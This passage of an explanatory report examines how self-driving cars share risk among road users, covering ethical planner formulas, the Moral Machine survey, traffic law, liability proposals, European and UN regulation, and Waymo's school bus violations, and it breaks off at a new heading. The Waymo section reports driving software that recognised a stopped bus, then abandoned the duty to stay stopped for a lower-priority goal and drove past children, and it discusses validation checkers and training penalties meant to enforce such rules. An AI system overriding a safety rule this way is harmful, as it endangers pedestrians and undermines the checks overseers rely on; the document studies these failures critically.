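Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues objected in 2026 that road users can differ greatly in what they know. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software has the planned path, but the other driver may not know the car is there. Tolksdorf's planner therefore calculates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. For the second calculation, it estimates how uncertain that person is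 about what the car will do.

They compared three versions. The egoistic version used only the first risk, the altruistic version used only the second, and the collective version averaged the two. Of their 683 scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded motorway traffic. They ran the altruistic and collective versions at three levels of uncertainty.

The collective version lowered other people's risk scores in return for a small rise in the car's own. The altruistic version had the worst overall results. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did.

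Considering other people's knowledge did not always slow the car. In one merge, the collective version took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and used a larger gap further back. Across the merging scenarios, it travelled an average of 94.2 metres at low uncertainty and 91.6 metres at high uncertainty, compared with 92.6 metres for the egoistic version.

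The weak point is the estimate of what other people know. Models for estimating this barely exist, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand and kept it the same for everyone in a scenario. On a real street, a car would have to distinguish a pedestrian who has seen it from one who is looking at a phone.

### Learning from rare, severe events

Li and Okhrin used Geisslinger's total, equality and worst-off formulas to train a network. In recorded traffic the risk is close to zero almost all the time, so the network had few dangerous moments to learn from. They therefore used prioritised replay, in which the training software stores past moments and reuses them, most often choosing those where the network's predictions of reward or risk were furthest from what happened. The software also changes the weight it gives each kind of error as their relative sizes change.

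They trained the network on 1,300 scenarios that Waymo had recorded in US cities and tested it on 75 others. These are the average risk scores at the strictest of their three risk limits:

| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ethical cost, no prioritised replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Full method, selfish cost | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Full method, ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |

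In one test, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with congested oncoming traffic. The full method kept its distance, while the versions without a risk cost or prioritised replay tried to overtake.

Prioritised replay seems to have made a large difference. The gap between the ethical and selfish costs is less certain, because it is small compared with the variation between scenarios. Li and Okhrin concluded that protecting others also protects the car, but this benefit may depend on the settings, because at the loosest limit the selfish version was slightly safer for the car (0.025 against 0.031).

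### What the weights conceal

A weighted sum can determine who bears a risk without anyone noticing the moral choice. Few people would guess that changing an exponent from 25 to 30 could transfer risk from a rider to a pedestrian. Li and Okhrin's reward formula deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 15 for leaving the road and 10 for hitting a vehicle. These numbers are also moral judgements, although a separate penalty for risk gives pedestrians further protection.

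Combining principles doesn't remove the conflicts between them. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticises Geisslinger's planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the criticism is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose one another. Geisslinger defends combining principles by arguing that each goes wrong when used alone. For instance, the total principle would give one person a 50 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm rather than give two people a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. This is a good reason to consider several principles, but it doesn't justify any particular way of weighting them.

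The survey is of limited help in choosing the weights. Its 247 participants, mostly young men and mostly from Germany, each answered nine questions about dividing risk between two strangers. For 81 per cent of participants, the formula could match all nine answers with some set of weights, compared with about 7 per cent if they had answered at random, so it captures something about how people judge these cases. But the participants disagreed widely about the weights, and Geisslinger described the average as a compromise, not a consensus. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that policymakers and society may also rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. Deciding who should set the weights is therefore a political question as well as a technical one.

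One advantage of written weights is that outsiders can test them. A company could publish the choices its weights produce in a standard set of cases, and people would learn more from those choices than from the weights themselves. Useful cases might come from the scenarios in Geisslinger's simulations where the principles led to different paths. In most scenarios the paths were similar, but in some they were more than 15 metres apart after two seconds.

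### Fragile bodies and heavy cars

A planner that estimates harm may treat people differently because of how easily they are injured. Goodall's example of a car that hits the motorcyclist with a helmet shows how this can punish people for protecting themselves. Geisslinger's harm model avoids that case because it leaves out helmets. Its inputs include whether someone is inside a vehicle and how heavy the vehicle is, so it can move risk towards people in large cars. This is easier to defend, since a heavy car endangers others in a way that a helmet doesn't, although a passenger may not have chosen the car.

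Because the model leaves out personal characteristics, it underestimates the danger to older people. An 80-year-old pedestrian is more likely to be seriously hurt than a 25-year-old in the same collision, but the model gives both the same harm score. Adding age to the formula would conflict with the German ethics code, which prohibits distinctions based on personal features, and would require the car to guess people's ages. A designer could instead assume that every pedestrian is as fragile as an elderly one. This would protect older people without sorting anyone by age, but it would add some delay.

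### Equality by making someone worse off

The equality score improves when the person in greater danger becomes safer or when the safer person is put in more danger. Geisslinger gives an extreme example in which following the equality principle means choosing certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them. The simulations suggest a milder version of the problem. Compared with the total principle, using equality alone reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 0.69 but increased harm to the car's occupants by 5.42.

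In the combined formula, the total principle counteracts the equality principle. Suppose the person at lowest risk faces a little more danger and nothing else changes. The total part of the cost rises in proportion to w_B, the weight on the total, and the equality part falls in proportion to 2 × w_E, where w_E is the weight on equality. The combined cost therefore falls with this pointless increase in risk whenever w_E is more than half of w_B.

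For example, suppose one person's risk rises from 0.001 to 0.005 while another's stays at 0.005. With Geisslinger's survey weights, the total and equality parts of the cost rise from about 0.0021 to 0.0027, so the planner would avoid the change. With equal weights, they fall from about 0.0023 to 0.0017. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2022 simulations, so that version of the planner could choose a path that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's.

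The responsibility term can bring the problem back. Geisslinger kept r below 1 so that endangering a responsible person for no benefit would never improve a path's score. But if the person at lowest risk is, say, a lorry driver with an r above about 0.55, then with the survey weights a path also scores better if it puts that driver in more danger. A simple safeguard would be to reject, before scoring, any path that is worse for someone and better for nobody.

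### People the software does not recognise

Like written prohibitions, these formulas can't protect someone the software fails to recognise as a person, a point Chen and colleagues also make about their night-time crossing. Uber's software at first labelled the woman in Tempe a "vehicle", and Geisslinger's harm model would have treated her under that label as though she had a car body around her. The total, equality and worst-off scores would all leave out a person labelled as debris.

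The simulations largely avoid this problem. Geisslinger modelled uncertainty about where road users would go, but not about whether the car had detected or classified them correctly. Li and Okhrin assumed reliable perception and calculated risk from the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random error added. The results are therefore evidence about how a planner shares risk among people it has already detected.

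Part of the remedy is to include possible people in the formula. Suppose a dark shape has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a person, the car is certain to hit it on its current path, and the harm to a person would be 0.8. The risk is then 0.005 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.004. That is as high as the pedestrian's risk when the car in the earlier example steers wide, so the planner would give it significant weight.

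The worst-off score ignores probability, so it would assign a harm of 0.8 to every plastic bag that had any chance of being a person. A designer would have to exclude objects that are very unlikely to be people from that score, which means choosing another threshold.

Engineers could also add missed detections and wrong labels to the simulations and check whether the planner still protects vulnerable road users. Road tests would provide stronger evidence. TUM, the Munich university where Geisslinger and colleagues developed the planner, announced plans to try it on a research vehicle called EDGAR. A few test drives would reveal faults in ordinary traffic, but engineers would probably have to use a dummy to test how the car responds to someone lying in the road.

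## Which moral rules should the car follow, and who should choose them?

Whoever sets a planner's weights and limits decides how much danger strangers must accept. Those numbers could be based on public preferences, expert recommendations, existing traffic law, or what a careful human driver would do. The best-known research asked the public about a kind of case that drivers almost never face.

### Choosing whom to hit

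In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five people on the first and one on the second. This became known as the trolley problem. In the version for driverless cars, the brakes have failed, and the car will kill one group of people if it goes straight and another if it swerves.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put such dilemmas to the public on a website. In each session, visitors saw 13 dilemmas and clicked on the outcome they preferred from the two possible in each. One dilemma was random, and the software drew the other 12 from about 26 million combinations, with two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians,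 and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so visitors spared the young roughly three times out of four. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

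Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also favoured women and fit people more. The preference for people who were crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, but people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

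A carmaker could turn these survey results into weights, but the software would then have given less protection to the woman in Tempe and the man in Dallas, because both were crossing away from a crosswalk. Awad and colleagues thought policymakers should know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. But the researchers didn't recommend copying public opinion.

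The survey is also weak evidence of what people want. Its respondents volunteered and probably resembled the young, technically minded people who use the internet most. Every dilemma forced them to favour one side. In a 2020 study, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, and most people chose it when the two sides differed in personal features such as sex and age.

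### Do trolley cases tell engineers anything?

The Moral Machine survey described dilemmas in which the car could determine with certainty who everyone was and who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that this is technologically unrealistic. Software that cannot reliably tell a person from debris is very unlikely to tell a doctor from a criminal, two of the characters in the survey.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made a broader case in 2016 against comparing self-driving car crashes to trolley cases. In a trolley case, one person decides in a moment, whereas engineers, companies and regulators decide together how a car will behave, long before any crash. Trolley cases also set aside moral and legal responsibility, which matter a great deal on real roads. Their outcomes are known in advance, while a car has to act on probabilities. As Chen and colleagues summarise it,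 the ethics of driving is mostly about sharing risk fairly between road users.

Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that ordinary situations deserve more attention, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Noah Goodall had similarly argued for treating the problem as risk management. A fleet makes these choices so often that a slightly worse setting for how its cars pass cyclists could cause more collisions than all its true trolley cases.

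In 2020, Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases by arguing that a thought experiment doesn't have to be likely, because its purpose is to isolate one morally relevant factor. For example, a designer might want to know whether a pedestrian's own carelessness should reduce the protection a car gives them. On a real street, carelessness is hard to separate from poor visibility, speed and doubt about what the person will do next. A trolley case can hold these fixed so that the designer can judge whether carelessness matters by itself. If it doesn't matter there, the designer needs some other reason to include a term like the responsibility term in Geisslinger's planner, which discounts the risk to careless pedestrians.

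Keeling's defence justifies using trolley cases to test principles, but it doesn't justify using trolley surveys to set weights, because a preference between two certain deaths doesn't show how many seconds a car should wait to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone.

Surveys can ask about smaller risks directly. In a study published in 2024, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl showed a representative sample of Germans ordinary traffic situations in an interactive graphic and asked how a driverless car should drive. Participants' answers differed from what would minimise the chance of a collision, and many accepted some extra risk to themselves to make other road users safer. This is encouraging because earlier surveys about certain death had found that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers but prefer not to ride in them. People may be more willing to accept a small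 risk than to give up their lives, or they may be more generous in a survey than they would be when buying a car.

### Traffic law and its exceptions

Traffic law has an obvious advantage as a source of rules. Legislatures have already adopted it, everyone on the road is supposed to know it, and much of it is exact enough for software. For example, German law requires drivers to go no faster than a speed at which they can stop within the distance they can see. For a car with response time ρ and braking b, and a visible clear stretch of length s, this becomes

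v × ρ + v² ÷ (2 × b) ≤ s

A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop within a clear stretch of 20 metres from speeds up to about 49 km/h, and within 10 metres from up to about 32 km/h.

The German rule protects someone lying in the road better than a risk threshold does. With a threshold, the car drives on unless it has enough evidence of a person, whereas the German rule requires it to be able to stop before any stretch it hasn't seen to be clear, whether or not a dark shape there turns out to be a person. An engineer would still have to decide how sure the software must be that a stretch is clear, and the car could still stop needlessly for a flattened cardboard box.

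Sometimes breaking a traffic rule is safer than obeying it. If a child runs out and the car can miss her only by steering across a solid line, few people would want it to stay in its lane. A car at a red light may also have to edge over the stop line to let an ambulance through. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires cars to obey traffic rules but also to give the protection of human life the highest priority, which suggests that the car should cross the line to avoid the child but doesn't say so explicitly. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars did state an exception. They required manufacturers to certify that their cars would obey the state's traffic code except where breaking it was necessary to make occupants or other road users safer.

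Many of the exceptions drivers make to traffic rules are for convenience. Crossing a double line to pass a parked van saves time, but waiting behind it would usually be at least as safe. Tesla's rolling stop was also a written exception to a traffic rule, and it made nobody safer. A regulator could separate convenience exceptions from safety exceptions by requiring the manufacturer to show whose risk each one reduces. An exception that only saves time may still be reasonable, as with the van, but the manufacturer should then have to justify it by the delay it spares other people, not by safety.

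Rules can also conflict with instructions. The opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) gives the examples of a police officer waving traffic through against the signal and a construction worker directing cars round an obstruction. Tsipursky would require manufacturers to list such situations, demonstrate what the car does in each, and show what happens when its confidence drops. Explicit rules fit well here because the situations are foreseeable and the right response doesn't depend on fine judgements of probability.

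### The computer driver's duty of care

A driver can obey traffic law and still be negligent, which legally means failing to take reasonable care. For example, someone who passes a school at the speed limit while children are getting out of cars may be negligent. Negligence is the usual basis for claims after ordinary crashes, but it normally applies to people, and a driverless car has no human driver to sue.

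In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose closing this gap with a legal fiction. A court could treat the automated system as a "Computer Driver" and find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would then pay for the harm. Koopman and Widen also propose rules for sharing blame when a car hands control to a human shortly before a crash.

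The main alternative is product liability, under which the injured person usually has to prove that the car was defective. For a software fault, that can mean hiring experts to examine code that the manufacturer wants to keep secret. Koopman's 2023 summary, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, keeps product liability for its more usual role and leaves everyday crashes to negligence. A court applying this proposal to the Tempe crash could have asked whether an attentive driver would have braked for a woman walking across a lit road, without needing to understand action suppression or the changing labels. The NTSB's finding that such a driver would have had time to brake would have been strong evidence on that question.

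Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue that treating a driverless car's software as a driver requires a statute. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. If a driverless car is only equipment, responsibility for deciding who pays for a crash could shift from the states to the federal government. Calling the software a driver keeps that responsibility with the states.

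In the dark, the careful-human standard can require less of a car than it could do. Suppose a car's lidar detects a low shape that a careful human would not have seen in time. If the car drives on and kills someone, its manufacturer can argue that a human driver would have done the same. The German rule about visible distance weakens this argument, since a careful human would have been driving slowly enough to stop. But the manufacturer could still make it where streetlights or oncoming headlights would have misled even a careful human. A court could avoid this by treating what the car had detected as part of the circumstances and asking what a careful driver who knew about the shape would have done.

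In a paper on how safe is safe enough, Koopman and Widen list several criteria that a driverless car must meet together, including causing less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, not driving negligently, and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A hypothetical example shows why a single number can't replace these criteria. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars covering the same distance would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths would double.

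Courts apply a duty of care after a collision, by comparing what the car did with what a careful driver would have done. The car's planner cannot apply it as a rule while driving, but the duty affects the software indirectly, because a company that expects to lose such cases has a reason to write stricter limits.

### Germany's ethical rules

The first official attempt to write down ethical rules for driverless cars came from Germany. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister had appointed, published 20 rules. They were guidelines and not law. Several of them bear on how a car treats people on the road:

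| Rule | What it requires | Could software apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Authorities may license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human driving | No, it is a test for the licensing authority |
| 5 | Cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users | No, it is a goal without a speed or a level of risk |
| 7 | Cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people | Yes, as a ranking, if the car can tell them apart |
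| 9 | No distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution | Yes, by leaving these features out of the formula |
| 9 | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved | Only once someone defines who is involved |

Rule 8 adds that programmers can't standardise a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, put it more bluntly in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*: "Programmers should not decide who lives and ..." But any planner that can choose between braking and steering will sometimes move danger from one person to another. Under Rule 8, engineers should not write a table of victims, but the rule gives little help with setting the planner's weights that have the same effect in less dramatic cases.

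Rule 9 conflicts with the preference for sparing the young found in the Moral Machine experiment, as Awad and colleagues pointed out. Its own provisions are also in tension, because it prohibits offsetting victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A planner that minimizes the total risk to everyone reduces injuries on average, but in a particular case it may endanger one person to protect two others, which looks very much like offsetting.

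Germany turned some of this into binding law in 2021. Its road traffic act now requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and, when danger to life is unavoidable, does not weigh people by personal characteristics. Software could apply both rules. The detailed requirements are in the transport ministry's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on approving and operating such cars within defined areas. It was last amended by a law of May 2026.

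### European rules

In September 2020, an independent group of 14 experts advising the European Commission published recommendations on the ethics of driverless cars. The group recommended handling dilemmas through general principles for distributing risk, reducing the extra danger that vulnerable road users face, and investigating when a car may break a traffic rule. The recommendations aren't binding, and they set goals without formulas.

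The Commission's 2022 regulation on approving driverless vehicles is binding, and two of its clauses are almost precise enough to write as code. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not apply any weighting based on personal characteristics, and it may not rank the protection of people outside the vehicle below the protection of those inside. An inspector could test compliance with the second clause by swapping the rider and a pedestrian in a simulated scenario, giving them the same risks, and checking whether the car's choice favoured the rider. A planner that counted only its own passengers' risk would fail this test.

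Under a third clause, the car should take account of how vulnerable road users are. This is compatible with the ban on weighing personal characteristics if vulnerability refers to a person's situation, such as being on foot or on a bicycle, as it does in Geisslinger's harm model. If it also covered age, the two clauses could conflict, since old people are more easily hurt.

Other requirements in the regulation are much vaguer. Cars must drive at "safe speeds", keep "appropriate distances" and show "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians, including hidden ones. The regulation is more exact about comfort. A vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers must keep its jerk below 5 metres per second cubed, except in an emergency. Uber's original limit in Tempe was the same figure.

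The regulation has had limited reach so far because the EU's small-series approval scheme for such vehicles covered at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to Europalov. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), but not yet for robotaxis.

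### What counts as competent and careful?

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the new UN rules instead require manufacturers to use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show the authorities that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

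The central standard, "competent and careful", is therefore a general goal. Under the proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no method counts as better than another. Some methods compare the car with a model of a reference driver. Others assess the car's behaviour, which could mean checking that it does what careful drivers do. The choice of method could decide a case like the one in Santa Monica. Waymo says its car did better than a reference driver, but a behavioural check might include slowing down outside a school at drop-off time.

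The UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles in advance will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless too many of them object. A parallel text for countries with other systems, such as the United States, doesn't bind them automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in that agreement are expected to start their own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to notify the UN forum if they decide they can't.

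Britain has put a similar standard into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and at improving road safety. The Act also requires a self-driving car to be capable of travelling "legally", which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This definition allows some risk but sets no numerical limit, so software can't apply it until someone supplies one.

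According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, while European authorities approve vehicles before sale. No US federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force in May 2026. Tsipursky reports that NHTSA said in July it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards. In November, he was still urging the agency to include exceptional situations in them. Until those standards exist, there is no federal rule or agreed federal goal for how much risk a driverless car may impose on a pedestrian.

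California requires permits for driverless cars. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The software can apply most of these rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, but the rules cover only part of careful driving.

### Who sets the numbers?

These texts are most precise about whom a car may not discriminate against and least precise about how much risk it may take. Manufacturers, which profit from smoother and faster rides, are therefore left to set the risk limits. An approval authority may review their reasoning, but a pedestrian would have no way of knowing a car's limit.

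Expert panels can also overlook some interests. The German commission's 14 members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of a motoring club, but no representative of a pedestrian or cyclist organisation. The commission did recommend publishing guidance on programming cars and having an independent body review it. Tsipursky similarly calls for a plain-language document for each city's residents, explaining how robotaxis behave around pedestrians, school buses and emergency crews.

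Parliaments are well suited to setting prohibitions such as the ban on weighing people by age, because these express people's equal standing and don't depend on how good the sensors are. Numerical limits need revising as sensors improve, so a public regulator is better placed to set them, after consulting people who will never ride in the cars. It could start with the most important ones, such as how fast software must assume a hidden child could run out near a school. The regulator would probably get some of these numbers wrong at first, but people outside the company could see them and argue for better ones.

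## Do explicit rules hold up in the cars now on the road?

A published rule protects people only if cars follow it, and school bus laws are a good test of whether they do. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped. Following this rule requires no estimate of risk or comparison between lives, so it should be among the easier ones for software. Waymo's robotaxis have broken it and similar rules in other states dozens of times since 2025.

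### A year of passed buses

An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 led NHTSA to open a federal inquiry that October. According to the document that opened it, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the left side past the stop arm.

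The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that record illegal passes. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. One car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during the morning and afternoon hours when buses run. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined because it believed its latest software had improved safety enough.

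Waymo installed that software between 5 and 17 November. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, but the last was on 14 November, so they don't show that the fix failed once every car had it. The unfinished rollout doesn't explain the later violations as easily. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By mid-January the Austin count was 24, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported a further case on 25 March 2026.

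In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to the blog post Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually depends on a camera. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argued that the videos probably showed only a small share of the incidents, because many districts have no such cameras on their buses.

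The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents too. Its case HWY26FH008 is a separate inquiry, into the Santa Monica collision.

### Perception, priorities and remote advice

A car can pass a bus illegally because it doesn't detect the signals, because it detects them and fails to act on them, or because a person gives it bad advice. The record contains some evidence of each.

The evidence is weakest for a failure of perception. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the Atlanta bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. A stop arm is on the left of the bus, so this is plausible for a car approaching from the right. But the car also drove past a second arm, which extends from the front bumper to keep children from walking too close to the bonnet. In some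 of the Austin videos, a Waymo passed the first of a bus's two stop arms, then halted abruptly before the second. Software that recognised the signals late would behave like this, though a video can't establish the cause.

Waymo gave a much clearer account of the second kind of failure in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

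In these cases the car recognised the bus and began to obey the rule, then abandoned it for a less important one. A rulebook of the kind nuTonomy used would have prevented this by ranking "stay stopped for a school bus" above "do not block priority vehicles". Waymo's fix did much the same, and the software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still. The filing does not specify whether engineers had written the duty to stop as a rule or the software had learned it. Either way, an update to the separate prediction component was enough to make the cars stop obeying it.

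This fault can't account for all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations, so at least seven had another cause or one Waymo had not traced. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any before the August release must have had a different cause.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the third kind of failure, which occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo travelling towards a school bus was the first oncoming vehicle to stop. It sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

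The agent made the mistake, but Waymo had designed the car to proceed on a single answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's own software gives a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 1 time in 50. The odds that the signals are active are 9 to 1 before the agent answers. A "No" is 49 times more likely if the signals are off, so it lowers the odds to 9 to 49, leaving about a 16 per cent chance that they are active. A car that treated the answer as evidence rather than as an order would have asked again or waited. A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria its software and its remote staff use to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

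Human drivers often break this rule too. Five ordinary vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, and Austin's cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of these, but the comparison means little unless we know how often its cars meet a stopped bus, a number NHTSA has also requested. The cars in a fleet also share their software, so the 24 violations are more like repeat offences by one driver than single offences by 24 drivers. The district's officials credit the cameras with reducing repeat offences by human drivers, but Waymo received the same tickets and its cars kept breaking the rule for months.

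### From modules to learned models

Driving software has changed a great deal since Uber's test car in Tempe. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry once used many specialised modules, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green. Waymo found these unmaintainable at scale and replaced them with fewer, larger learned models. It wanted data, rather than what it called "brittle human priors", to determine what matters in a scene. Explicit moral rules are a kind of human prior, so the change makes them harder to accommodate.

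Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which two parts feed a decoder. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The second, slower part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It interprets images using knowledge learned largely from text. The decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The full models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

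The decoder works much like a chatbot. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 talk for Waymo, Vanhoucke described paths as sentences whose words are small movements. The model builds a path by choosing one movement after another and, like a language model, improves with more data and computing power.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a higher standard favours the company with the longest record.

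### A checker with a veto

Such a system can keep an explicit rule by having the learned model propose paths and a separate program reject those that break the rule. Waymo says it does this with a validation layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

The checker needs facts that the rule can refer to. For the school bus rule, these would be something like "school bus, stop arm out, 20 metres ahead". Waymo's models produce a list of objects and their attributes alongside their internal signals, partly to make this kind of checking possible. A network that outputs only steering commands provides no such list, so its checker would need its own perception system.

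A checker guarantees that no forbidden path reaches the controls if the facts are correct and the rule is right, but it can't correct a mistake in the facts. Suppose the planner wrongly tries to pass a stopped bus in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the checker fails to stop it 1 time in 100. Suppose also that the perception system misses the signals in 1 of every 5,000 encounters, so the planner and the checker both treat the road as open.

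| | Illegal passes per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 100 from bad planning + 20 from missed signals = 120 |
| Planner and checker | 1 from bad planning + 20 from missed signals = 21 |

The checker removes nearly all the planning errors and none of the perception errors. Making it stricter would barely help, but giving it separate sensors and detection software might.

A checker can also contain the wrong rule. One that allowed a car to move off for a priority vehicle would have approved the manoeuvres that led to Waymo's recall. Neither of Waymo's posts on its technology mentions school buses, so they don't explain why the validation layer failed to stop the cars. Waymo says the layer is itself based on AI, and partly on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A learned checker may recognise more kinds of danger than a short written program, but engineers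 can't prove that it always enforces a rule, although they can prove this for the simple monitors built for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Penalties in training

Engineers can also train the driving model to follow the rule. Waymo trains its model partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions. A second model, the Critic, checks simulated and real trips for bad driving. A designer could penalize the driving model whenever its simulated car passes a stopped school bus.

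Like Li and Okhrin's limit on average risk, this penalty doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for a particular bus, and its effect depends on how often stopped buses appear in training. If 1 in 10,000 simulated trips includes a stopped school bus and the penalty is 100 points, a car that passes every stopped bus loses an average of only 0.01 points per trip. Training may do more to make ordinary turns a fraction of a second faster than to correct the car's behavior around buses. Engineers can include many more stopped buses in training, much as Li and Okhrin replayed rare dangerous moments, but only if they know that buses are a problem.

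A learned rule is also hard to inspect, and a retrained model needs testing again. But training can handle unfamiliar cases better than a checker. A network that has learned to wait for many kinds of bus may also wait for one with an unusual stop arm, even if a written rule that depends on a particular label would not apply.

### Reasoning in words

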